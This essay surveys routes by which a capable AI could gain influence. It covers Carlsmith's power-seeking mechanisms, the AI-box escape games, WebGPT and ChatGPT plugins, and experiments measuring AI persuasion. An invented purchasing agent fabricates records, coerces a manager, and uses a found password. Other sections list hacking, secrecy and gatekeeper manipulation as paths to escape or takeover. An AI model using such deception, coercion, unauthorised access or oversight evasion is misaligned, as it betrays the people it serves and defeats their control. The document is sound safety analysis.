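# Routes by which a capable AI system could gain influence over the world

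## What it means for an AI system to gain influence, and the main routes

An AI system has influence when it can change what happens in the world, whether or not it seeks that ability. A chatbot has a little influence when someone acts on its answer. An AI agent, which pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, usually has more. Tools are software functions that can, for example, read a file, send an email or make a payment. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes how such an agent typically works. A user states an objective in ordinary language, and a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots, draws up a plan. Other software carries out the plan and reports the results, which the model uses to revise the plan. The model itself only produces text, but tools can turn some of that text into actions, such as making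 a payment or deleting a file.

Influence in this sense is close to what philosophers call power, of which they distinguish two kinds. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) describes these as power over someone, the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise have done, and power to do things, the capacity for a broad range of actions. An assistant whose recommendations a manager follows has a little power over the manager, and an assistant with a company credit card has power to buy things. Neither kind of power is sinister in itself. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who sets the training regime and decides who plays where, with the team's consent and for its benefit. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers the players.

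A system can also have influence without seeking it. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) lists three ways in which AI systems might end up with power: they pursue it as a means to some other goal, they pursue it for its own sake, or they gain it without aiming at it, "e.g. because humans gave it to them". Ngo calls systems influence-seeking only in the first two cases. A program built to make money on the stock market may accumulate a great deal of it, but the program is not influence-seeking if it has no grasp of how its trades affect society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue, in a paper discussed in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that competition alone could shift much of society's work to AI systems, even if those systems don't seek influence.

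The usual reason to expect an AI system to seek influence is that power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls power useful "almost by definition" because having more options makes it likelier that a preferred outcome is within reach. A system that plans well in pursuit of a badly chosen objective will therefore, other things equal, have an incentive to gain money or computing power and to keep itself running. He cites a rudimentary case, an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated players were rewarded only for hiding and finding, yet learned to grab and lock movable blocks and ramps. The general claim is called instrumental convergence, and several philosophers have recently attacked it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would serve many goals but denies that a system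 would therefore pursue it. Money would serve his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a system could seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently, just as states seek power without obliterating every competitor. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even randomly selected desires would bias a rational agent towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance, but this is weaker than the thesis Nick Bostrom made famous. Tarsney defends a "non-trivial grain of truth" in the claim but doubts how much it predicts. An agent content with most outcomes would want protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please would want better odds of the few good ones, so without knowing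 the agent's preferences, one often cannot say which option gives it more power. Tarsney thinks the prediction is stronger where near-absolute power is within reach. Thorstad also relies on how well language models recognise moral reasons, but this seems the weaker part of his case, since Carlsmith had already observed that a system can know how people want it to behave and still have other objectives. Predicting what a particular agent will do requires evidence beyond these general arguments.

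### The four routes

An AI system's output can affect the world by four routes. Persuasion changes what people believe or choose by giving them information, arguments or framings. Delegated access consists of the accounts, files, tools or authority that a person or organisation knowingly gives the AI. Resource acquisition means obtaining money, computing power or human labour that the AI can put to further use. Unauthorised access means using a computer system without permission from anyone entitled to give it.

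In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) sorted the ways an AI might achieve autonomy into three groups. It might escape, either by manipulating people or through a technical weakness. Early discussion concentrated on this route, which the AI-box experiments of the early 2000s acted out as a conversation between two people. Its makers might also release it voluntarily, for profit or under competitive pressure, for criminal or ethical reasons, in desperation, or because they felt confident that it was safe. Or it might be in control while still officially confined. Sotala gives the example of an AI that only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

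*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion, deception and coercion for AI agents that steer other agents, but the definitions draw on work about people and apply easily to them. In persuasion, the target takes the information or argument into its own reasoning and comes to prefer the action. Deception supplies false premises, so that the target reasons to a wrong conclusion. It requires different skills from persuasion, namely spotting what the target cannot check and keeping a false story consistent. Coercion makes some of the target's options worse by threatening or imposing penalties. The three often occur together. For example, a threat may work better with a justification that helps the target to rationalise giving in. The line between persuasion and deception is also less clear than the definitions suggest, because a framing can mislead without containing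 a false sentence. Any list of routes to influence should include deception and coercion separately from persuasion, because all three act through somebody else's decision but the word "persuasion" does not cover lies or threats.

An invented example shows how the routes compare. A furniture maker uses an AI agent as a purchasing assistant and instructs it to keep material costs low and deliveries on time. The agent forms a plan that includes replacing the firm's varnish supplier, Alder, with a competitor, Birch.

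An AI agent trying to get a company to switch suppliers from Alder to Birch could write to the purchasing manager. If the manager switches because the memo accurately reports Alder's eleven late deliveries and Birch's lower quote, the agent has persuaded the manager. If the agent made up four of the late deliveries, it has deceived the manager. If it stops processing the manager's other orders until the switch goes through, it is coercing the manager.

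Or the manager may already have given the agent an account in the ordering system, with authority to choose suppliers for anything under £5,000. The agent can then place the next order with Birch without writing a memo, and the manager learns of it from the invoice, if at all. The case is less clear if the account allows a change of supplier but the manager meant the agent only to reorder stock. The manager has then delegated the access but not this use of it, and the ordering system will accept the change anyway.

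Acquiring resources increases an agent's influence indirectly. The agent might spend part of a research budget on a freelance inspector to visit both warehouses, rent extra computing power to forecast varnish prices, or negotiate a rebate and hold the credit for later. These steps don't move any varnish, but they leave the agent with more to work with next week, for this purpose or another.

In the last case, the agent finds the finance director's password in a shared spreadsheet, logs in as the director and approves a contract with Birch. This access is unauthorized even though the password was in plain view, because nobody entitled to give the agent access to the account had done so.

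The firm ends up with Birch in every version, and Birch may well be the better supplier. The versions differ in who made the decision and who had a chance to stop it. A manager who reads a memo can still say no, but one who has handed over an account has approved a whole class of actions in advance, most of which nobody has thought of yet. The switch could also happen without any plan, if the staff have approved the assistant's monthly recommendation for two years and no longer read it.

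### Carlsmith's eleven mechanisms

In his report, written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Carlsmith asks whether AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans and understand what power would do for them might permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the probability at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He also lists eleven factors and mechanisms that would affect whether such a system succeeded, but he offers them as illustrations and warns that they are speculative. Carlsmith did not assign them to routes, as the table does.

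| Mechanism | What it involves | Main route | Second route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability enhancement | Improving the system's own abilities, with more computing power, data, and trial and error | Resource acquisition | |
| Secrecy | Working where monitoring is thin, behind a shell company or under a human identity | Unauthorised access | |
| Hacking | Breaking into computers for money, information or control | Unauthorised access | |
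| Compute | Hacking, buying, renting or manufacturing processing power, for example to run copies | Resource acquisition | Unauthorised access |
| Financial resources | Investing, selling products and services, stealing, gaining influence over the wealthy | Resource acquisition | Unauthorised access |
| Automated infrastructure | Controlling factories, laboratories, vehicles, drones or power grids | Delegated access | Unauthorised access |
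| Human labour | Getting people to work for the system through pay, promises, persuasion or threats | Resource acquisition | Persuasion |
| Social influence | Shaping political debate, lobbying, weakening institutions, backing particular actors | Persuasion | |
| Technology development | Inventing or improving hardware, manufacturing or weapons | Resource acquisition | |
| Coordination | Copies of a system, or different systems, sharing information and acting together | Resource acquisition | |
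| Destructive capacity | Weapons, surveillance, attacks on food, water or energy | Unauthorised access | Delegated access |

Several mechanisms fall under two routes because Carlsmith sorts mostly by what a system would gain, while the routes describe how it would gain it. Renting a server is only resource acquisition. Hijacking a server also gains a resource, but through unauthorized access. The same is true of stealing money, and if the system gets its money by winning over a rich patron, it also uses persuasion. People may work for a system because it pays them, because it has convinced them of a cause, or because it blackmails them, which is coercion. A factory owner may install the system as controller, or the system may break in. Similarly, an armed force could hand over its drones, or the system could seize them.

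Secrecy and coordination fit the scheme badly because neither obtains anything by itself. Secrecy protects what a system has gained by any route. It matters most when the access is unauthorised, since an agent that openly hires a contractor on its employer's instructions has nothing to hide. Coordination makes a given number of copies of a system more effective, and it belongs under resource acquisition only because the copies need computing power to run.

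Part of Carlsmith's list goes back to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which named six "superpowers" that would be useful to an AI trying to take control. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises what each is for. Intelligence amplification lets the system improve its own intelligence. Strategizing helps it achieve distant goals and overcome opponents, and social manipulation helps it win support or get out of confinement. Hacking yields hardware, money and infrastructure, technology research yields military force and surveillance, and economic productivity earns money to spend on the rest. Carlsmith credits Bostrom's discussion in a footnote without saying which entries come from it, but five of the six superpowers have obvious counterparts among his eleven entries: capability enhancement, social influence, hacking, technology development and financial resources.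 Strategizing has no entry of its own, presumably because Carlsmith assumes from the start that the system can plan and has strategic awareness.

Carlsmith mostly added factors outside the system: how much infrastructure runs automatically, how closely people are watching, and how easily one can rent computing power. He also used a different standard. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, whereas Carlsmith's systems need not beat humans in every strategically relevant field. His list is therefore easier to apply to systems well short of superintelligence, and less vulnerable to an objection that the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised against Bostrom. Davis denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He noted that brain size grew much more before humans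 appeared than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse.

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours has published a shorter list of seven techniques, which overlaps heavily with Carlsmith's. The list includes computing power as one input to scaling up a system's capabilities and has no separate entries for secrecy, infrastructure or coordination. It also puts persuading and coercing people under one heading, which loses the distinction that Smith and colleagues draw. 80,000 Hours sensibly adds that a system good at deceiving people would find the other techniques easier too.

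### Why people would grant access anyway

Delegated access is the main route for only one of the eleven mechanisms. Carlsmith discusses it mostly elsewhere, when he asks why anyone would deploy a system that might seek power. He grants that people do not intentionally deploy systems that are obviously useless. Developers have little to gain from releasing a system that ignores instructions or tampers with its own reward signal, and even careless developers are likely to test a product at length first. The systems that reach the public will therefore mostly have proved useful and, as far as anyone could tell, well behaved. But good behaviour in tests does not guarantee good behaviour on every later input, particularly when the world is changing fast and nobody understands in depth how the system works. The more useful a system proves, the harder it becomes to withhold it because of a risk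 that no test has exposed.

Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to illustrate the pressure to use AI systems that may be dangerous. Scientists engineer chimpanzees with cognitive abilities well above those of humans, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for low-stakes intellectual work. With the right incentives, the chimpanzees would also design vaccines, clean energy prototypes and highly effective business or military strategies. They don't value being helpful for its own sake, and in some circumstances they would seize power, for instance to get more food. If a pandemic broke out, there would be strong pressure to ask them for a vaccine. Other people would then want help winning a senate race or making a billion dollars, and those who refused to use the chimpanzees would lose to those who did. Even if the chimpanzees cooperated sincerely at first, Carlsmith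 would not be surprised if using them in more and more ways gave them opportunities that made seizing power worthwhile. He thinks the same could happen with AI systems that people know or strongly suspect to be dangerous in some circumstances, because the pull towards using them "may simply be too great".

The story understates the problem in one respect, because its scientists know what the chimpanzees are like. With an AI system the evidence would probably be mixed, and a system with long-term objectives of its own might behave well in tests in order to be deployed, so people would have less reason to hold back than the scientists do. But Carlsmith points out that competition does not always make people reckless. Drug companies also compete to be first, without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces keep standards up. He also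 offers a less comforting comparison with climate change, where the people who profit from a risk suffer only a small part of the harm. The chimpanzee analogy cannot settle whether AI will be more like drug development or climate change.

The manager at the furniture firm faces the same pressure on a small scale. An assistant that has to ask before every order saves less time than one with its own account, and after six months of sensible orders, asking starts to seem like a formality.

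### From seeking power to having it

The chimpanzee story explains how a system might start to gain influence, but it does not show that the system would get far. Carlsmith included the eleven mechanisms partly to show that even a very capable system may run into serious limits when it seeks power, especially on a large scale. How much a system can gain by hacking depends on the defences at the time, which may themselves use AI. Self-improvement can require computing power and slow real-world experiments. A current chip factory costs billions of dollars, and large laboratories and factories are hard to hide. Other AI systems with different objectives may also get in the way. Carlsmith warns against treating "better than human" as if it meant "arbitrarily capable", when the two are far apart. He finds it plausible that people will see increasingly severe failures, such as deployed systems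 stealing money or taking control of infrastructure, and will manage to contain them, then respond with product recalls and new laws.

A reader who replied to 80,000 Hours' article argued that taking over the world would require a more perfect plan than any in history, because knowledge comes from testing and nobody can rehearse the subjugation of humanity. The reader added that a slow accumulation of power would leave time for rival AI systems to appear, and that in an open war today the machines would need electricity while their opponents could live without it. These are fair objections to a sudden and total takeover, but they are much weaker against smaller gains. An agent trying to get one contract signed or acquire a few more servers can fail repeatedly and try again, provided that nobody has withdrawn its access.

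An AI system could also gain power without doing anything that looks like an attack. In his entry on destructive capacity, Carlsmith notes that a system's central route could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as providing economically valuable goods and services. This kind of trade combines resource acquisition with delegated access, because customers pay for the service and also hand over the accounts it needs to work. If the purchasing assistant does well at the furniture maker, its vendor may sell it to ten thousand other firms, each of which willingly opens its ordering system for good commercial reasons. A slight bias towards Birch in how the assistant compares quotes would then decide which varnish suppliers survive, and each customer would see only its own reasonable order.

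## The AI-box experiments and the arrival of internet-connected chatbots

A firm may open its ordering system to an AI assistant without much thought. People in early discussions of advanced AI assumed that its makers would be much more cautious. A developer who feared a dangerous system could use what came to be called boxing, which meant running the system on a sealed computer and allowing it only to exchange text with its programmers.

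In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, set out to show that the weak point of an AI box would be the person guarding it. He argued that a mind that thinks faster and better than a human could talk its way out through a text-only terminal, however good the hardware security. People usually replied that a guard determined to refuse could always say no, whatever even a superhuman AI typed. Because no superhuman AI existed to test the claim, Yudkowsky offered to play the part of one.

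### Two hours in a chat channel

In the AI-box experiment, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who has sole authority to release it. They type to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the AI is still in the box at the end, its player pays the gatekeeper a sum they agreed on beforehand.

The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count. The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The fictional AI can promise immense riches, but the person playing it can't offer the gatekeeper $100. Within those limits, the AI player may lie, manipulate and otherwise ignore the usual ethical restraints on argument.

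The gatekeeper's main duty is to keep talking, so they can't spend the two hours listening to music. Stalling doesn't work, because the AI player supplies the result of any test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI produces one, and if the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the week passes at once. Gatekeepers may not consult friends or make the AI argue before an imaginary committee. Otherwise they can resist however they like, including by using bad logic, refusing to be persuaded or dropping out of character.

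Afterwards the players reveal only who won, unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because people who saw a winning argument would say it would never have worked on them. He wrote down most of these rules only after his second game. Until then the players had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time, although he reports that he followed the AI player's rules in both games.

Under a rule that looks odd in hindsight, the AI player did not win if the gatekeeper kept the AI in the box but let it send GET requests, the messages a browser uses to fetch web pages. Yudkowsky thought a real AI could obviously use such a connection to get loose, but to count as a win, the rules required the gatekeeper to decide to set the AI free.

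### Who got out

Yudkowsky won the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 with $10 at stake and against David McFadzean that July with $20 at stake. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* recounts that people then began offering him thousands of dollars to play. They seemed to him curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him, and he played three more games after checking that his opponents could afford to lose it. He won one, lost the next two and stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He has disclosed only two things about his method, that there was no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

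Others took up the game. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes two wins in 2013 by Tuxedage, a pseudonymous player who had lost as the AI some months earlier. Tuxedage won once as the AI, by escaping, and once as the gatekeeper, by keeping the AI in. Many challenges followed, and *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that Tuxedage accepted the two highest bidders, partly to find out whether the escape had been luck, and lost to both. Tuxedage then won twice more as the AI, and by the end of 2013 had three wins and three losses in that role. At least one other gatekeeper has published an account of losing, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

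Escapes still seem to be rare. Tuxedage told gatekeepers that they should win by default, and at the time knew of only one successful AI player besides Yudkowsky and Tuxedage, out of a great many attempts. Tuxedage advised AI players to write a script in advance, keep up a pace that leaves the gatekeeper no time to think, and look for whatever moves that particular gatekeeper emotionally. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who had let Tuxedage out, no longer stood by the decision after thinking it over, and described going through a "phase" of wanting to release the AI. With a real AI, reconsidering later would be little help, because the phase would only need to last until the gatekeeper released it.

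### What the games can support

The wins count against the claim Yudkowsky was attacking. Some people who could not imagine any argument that would persuade them to let the AI out were persuaded by a human within an evening. If a person can sometimes do this, a much better persuader could presumably do it more often. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and they don't support a much stronger conclusion.

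For the early games, Yudkowsky chose gatekeepers who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. They stood to gain $10 or $20 by refusing to let the AI out. In the three later games, which had higher stakes, two gatekeepers refused. The third later wrote that they had planned to ignore the money because they were interested in the methods. These results fit the suspicion that people with a strong reason outside the game to refuse will usually do so, and the guard of a dangerous AI would have a stronger reason than any bet. But a real AI could also make real offers, such as a cure for the guard's sick child, and five games are too few to separate these effects from luck.

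Secrecy further weakens the evidence. Without transcripts, outsiders cannot tell whether the winning arguments would work for an actual AI or only on someone who knows that nothing will happen if they give in. One person who read the log of Tuxedage's win confirmed that the players had followed the rules, but this does not help others judge the argument. Accounts of the stakes also differ. In the 2002 account, Yudkowsky would have paid McFadzean $20 for holding out. In a much later footnote, Yudkowsky recalls a gatekeeper who bet $20, with nothing staked in return, and paid it. The discrepancy is trivial, but most of what anyone knows about these games comes from the players' own reports.

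The set-up also leaves out most of the precautions a sensible laboratory would take. Real guards could leave the room, show the conversation to a colleague, or need a second signature before releasing the AI. In other ways the game is easier for the gatekeeper, since it lasts two hours rather than years and the opponent is only human. These differences do not exactly offset each other, and controlled experiments have since measured AI persuasion far better than the box games could.

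### A browser for GPT-3

While people argued over whether an AI could talk its way onto the internet, OpenAI connected its language model GPT-3 to the web because it tended to make things up when asked about obscure facts. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained the model to look things up. It received a question and a text summary of the current web page, and replied with one of a few commands: run a search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage, or stop and write the answer. It learned the commands from about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. The researchers then collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers, and used them to train a second model to score answers. In the best version, the browsing model wrote 64 answers to each question and the scoring model picked one. People preferred these answers to those of the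 human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69 per cent of the time.

The quotations mattered as much as the searching, because a person can check a claim against a source much more easily than against all of human knowledge. The idea came from people rather than from a model arguing for it, and the paper thanks Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, both known for their work on AI safety, for suggesting it.

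WebGPT had live access to the web during training as well as afterwards, and Nakano and colleagues worried that training might reward misuse of it. A model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if no human demonstrator had ever done this, a model that happened to try it would score well and learn to repeat it. They judged the actual risk very low, because WebGPT could only send searches to Microsoft's Bing and follow existing links, and was far too weak to turn that into anything more. They cited a science-fiction novel for the possibility that a more capable system might manage it. They concluded that the burden of proving a model safe enough for web access should rise with its capabilities, even in training, and suggested tests that would catch a model exploiting its access early. OpenAI said much the same when it announced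 the project, and added that it was working on internal safeguards.

### ChatGPT gets plugins

In March 2023, fifteen months after WebGPT, OpenAI began connecting its chatbot ChatGPT to the internet and to other companies' services. OpenAI explained in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that users had been asking for plugins since the chatbot's launch and that outside developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. OpenAI supplied two plugins itself, a web browser and a tool for running code that the model had written. Others came from companies such as the travel agency Expedia, the grocery service Instacart and the restaurant-booking site OpenTable.

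A developer could add a service with little work by describing it in a short file, partly in ordinary language. The model determined from the description when and how to use the service. New Atlas' *ChatGPT can now access the internet and run the code it writes* highlighted the plugin from Zapier, a company that links software products, as a way to reach about 5,000 more applications, including Gmail. Users apparently still had to click through to pay for things themselves.

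Before the launch, OpenAI had asked testers to look for ways to misuse plugins. They found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and carry out prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. The company started with a small group of users, ran the model's code without internet access, and restricted the browser to GET requests so that it could not submit forms. OpenAI said this last restriction would reduce some risks without eliminating them. Yudkowsky's rules had described almost the same kind of connection, which he thought a real AI could obviously use to escape, though he had a superhuman AI in mind and OpenAI did not.

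The plugins also made ChatGPT users the gatekeepers. Users picked plugins from a list before a conversation started, perhaps to book a restaurant table, whereas a gatekeeper in the game resolves to refuse and then has to listen to two hours of argument.

### Did the debate study the wrong route?

On one reading, the boxing debate focused on whether an AI could persuade a guard to let it out, when it should have focused on the access developers had their own reasons to give it. Yudkowsky now accepts much of this. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, calls the idea that laboratories would box advanced AI "rather quaint", because an AI that can read email and use the web makes more money. The page also states that AIs do not get internet access during training, which was not true of WebGPT.

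Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the old argument was only about manipulation. They say that an AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless, and that any channel that makes it useful also lets it do harm. They imagine an AI that may speak only to a woman named Alice. If Alice follows its instructions to build technology she doesn't understand, she has become its arms and legs, whether or not it has manipulated her. This is a better argument than the box game, though it proves less than they suggest. It works for inventions that nobody can check, but a boxed system could still be useful where checking is easy, as with a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify line by line. The 2002 games did not test this argument, because their rules gave the gatekeeper no work for the AI to do and therefore no practical reason to want it out, the motive that later mattered most.

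The opposite reading is that opening the box for a weak system is little guide to what anyone should do with a strong one. Nakano and colleagues defended WebGPT's internet access on the ground that the model was too weak to abuse it, reasoning that would count against giving the same access to a model capable of abuse. Critics doubted that developers would stop in time. In 2022, Hilton, one of WebGPT's lead researchers, published a post called *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, and one critic commented that the project was among OpenAI's most harmful. The critic agreed that GPT-3 posed no danger online, but thought the work would push the field towards training ever stronger models on the open web. Another commenter, who had taken part in early discussions about the project, replied that the case for risk had seemed very weak. This commenter thought that the danger came mainly from making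 models smarter, and that trusting a box to contain a smart and hostile one was itself a mistake. The commenter argued that developers should build an AI that would not stab them if it held a knife while their backs were turned, and that if they could not, they should not build it.

The critic was right about the direction. OpenAI took more precautions with plugins than with WebGPT, but it did not name a level of capability in its announcement at which it would stop giving models access. The reply does not make boxes pointless, since a developer often cannot tell in advance whether a model would do harm if given the means. OpenAI still isolated its code tool from the internet in 2023, accepting that this made the tool less useful.

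When a model is isolated, someone still decides when to let it out. That person has the same role as the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiments, but with colleagues and more time. In 2002 Yudkowsky listed several variants closer to this situation and left them for others to run. In one, each member of a committee can free the AI alone but is authorized to do so only together with the others, and the AI may talk to any of them in secret. Many companies work roughly like that, because more people can change a setting than are authorized to change it.

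## How far conversation with AI changes people's minds

The AI-box games, played mostly in secret, produced a handful of wins and losses. Researchers have since measured AI persuasion in tens of thousands of conversations, nearly all about politics or charity. Volunteers usually rate how much they agree with a statement, chat with an AI instructed to change their mind, and then rate the statement again. A comparison group chats about something unrelated, which shows how much ratings drift without persuasion.

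In all of these experiments, somebody told the AI to persuade people. The experiments therefore measure how much influence an AI could gain by talking, but not whether it would try without being told to.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models from four companies with human persuaders. They ran four experiments, in which the models and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals, typically for 14 minutes, and did not learn whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

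The AI faced four groups of people. The first was 132 ordinary members of the public, and the second was roughly the best tenth of the 1,154 people who had competed in an earlier persuasion tournament. The third was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which topics to use and were paid hourly for about eight hours of research. The fourth was canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performer in each skilled group won £1,000.

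| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI shifted people's views by about 13 points on average. Of the participants who opposed a proposal beforehand, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group. The researchers also estimated a score for each of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments, and none scored above the AI's average.

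This is much better evidence than the box games provide. The researchers published their data and two dozen example transcripts, and the human persuaders had money at stake. But the contest suited the AI in some ways. It took place entirely in writing and between strangers, and the software blocked copying and pasting, so nobody could use prepared passages. A salesperson on the telephone or a doctor writing to a longtime patient might do better.

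### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and spent about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second.

For the second experiment, 43 debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and check what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they improved by one point, which was too small a gain to distinguish from chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

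The researchers also held the AI's replies to about the length of the debaters' and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, the test cannot show which mattered more.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it fitted more information into each conversation. It made about 37 fact-checkable claims at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. Slowing the AI also did far more harm to its ratings for strength of argument and how much people had learned than to its ratings for being understanding or enjoyable to talk to.

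The number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies they still made fewer than five. Yet they were as persuasive as a slowed AI that made 12. Either their claims were more persuasive on average, or they persuaded partly by other means.

In an interview for Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg called slowing the models down "a concrete mitigation labs and regulators can act on". But a 90-second wait would make a chatbot useless for most of what people want from it, and a company could not easily slow down only the persuasive conversations. Even the slowed AI was as persuasive as a coached champion.

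### From opinions to actions

An AI that gains influence through people usually needs them to act. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and a conversation with the AI raised it by about 21p. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

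Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, using their own names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts about the issue was among the best of eight instructions for changing opinions, but the worst for getting people to sign. The best instruction for getting signatures let the AI mix all the techniques, including helping people plan when and how they would act. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but won signatures mainly from people who already sympathised.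 An AI that needed people to act on its behalf might therefore have the most success with those who already liked it. Users have campaigned to keep one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Most of the change in opinion wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children four and a half months earlier gave no more of a new bonus than anyone else. This fading matters a great deal when an election is six months away, but very little when the person acts the same afternoon, as the donors did and as a gatekeeper in the box game would.

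### What makes one model more persuasive than another

If a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on its size, only the few companies with the largest models would have very persuasive ones. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, tested whether size matters most. It had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain.

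Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Later training, which shapes how a model behaves once it can predict text, made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimate that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add slightly less than that.

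The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Training a model to copy the style of 9,000 successful conversations did not help noticeably, but adding a second model to choose its replies did. The persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the second model picked the one it predicted would shift the listener most. WebGPT's answers were chosen similarly, but by how much people liked them. This method made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. A company therefore can't prevent others from building a persuasive model by restricting its own large one.

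Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, the technique that made the consultancy Cambridge Analytica notorious, added less than half a point on average.

Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave this instruction to newer models in a study of 19,145 people. It made Anthropic's Claude models and xAI's Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT models considerably less so. For GPT-4.1, its persuasive effect fell from 17 percentage points to 13. In the same study, conversations with AI about immigration raised support for a policy by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign video.

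Some of the facts that the models cite are false. In the 2025 experiments, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. A model pressed for more and more claims probably runs short of accurate ones. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. People were also poor at detecting false claims. In the later contest with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no bearing on whether people thought their partner had lied.

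Models can also change people's minds when instructed to mislead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and people trusted AI more after hearing arguments for the conspiracy. But those arguments were much weaker when the models were told to use only accurate information, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for the conspiracy. Developers evidently have some control over what their models will argue, at least when the instruction to mislead is explicit.

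### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss an assigned subject for about ten minutes. Most people who open a chatbot want help with something like a recipe or a spreadsheet, and an AI that changes the subject to politics is easy to notice. In May 2025, Grok drew public ridicule when it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

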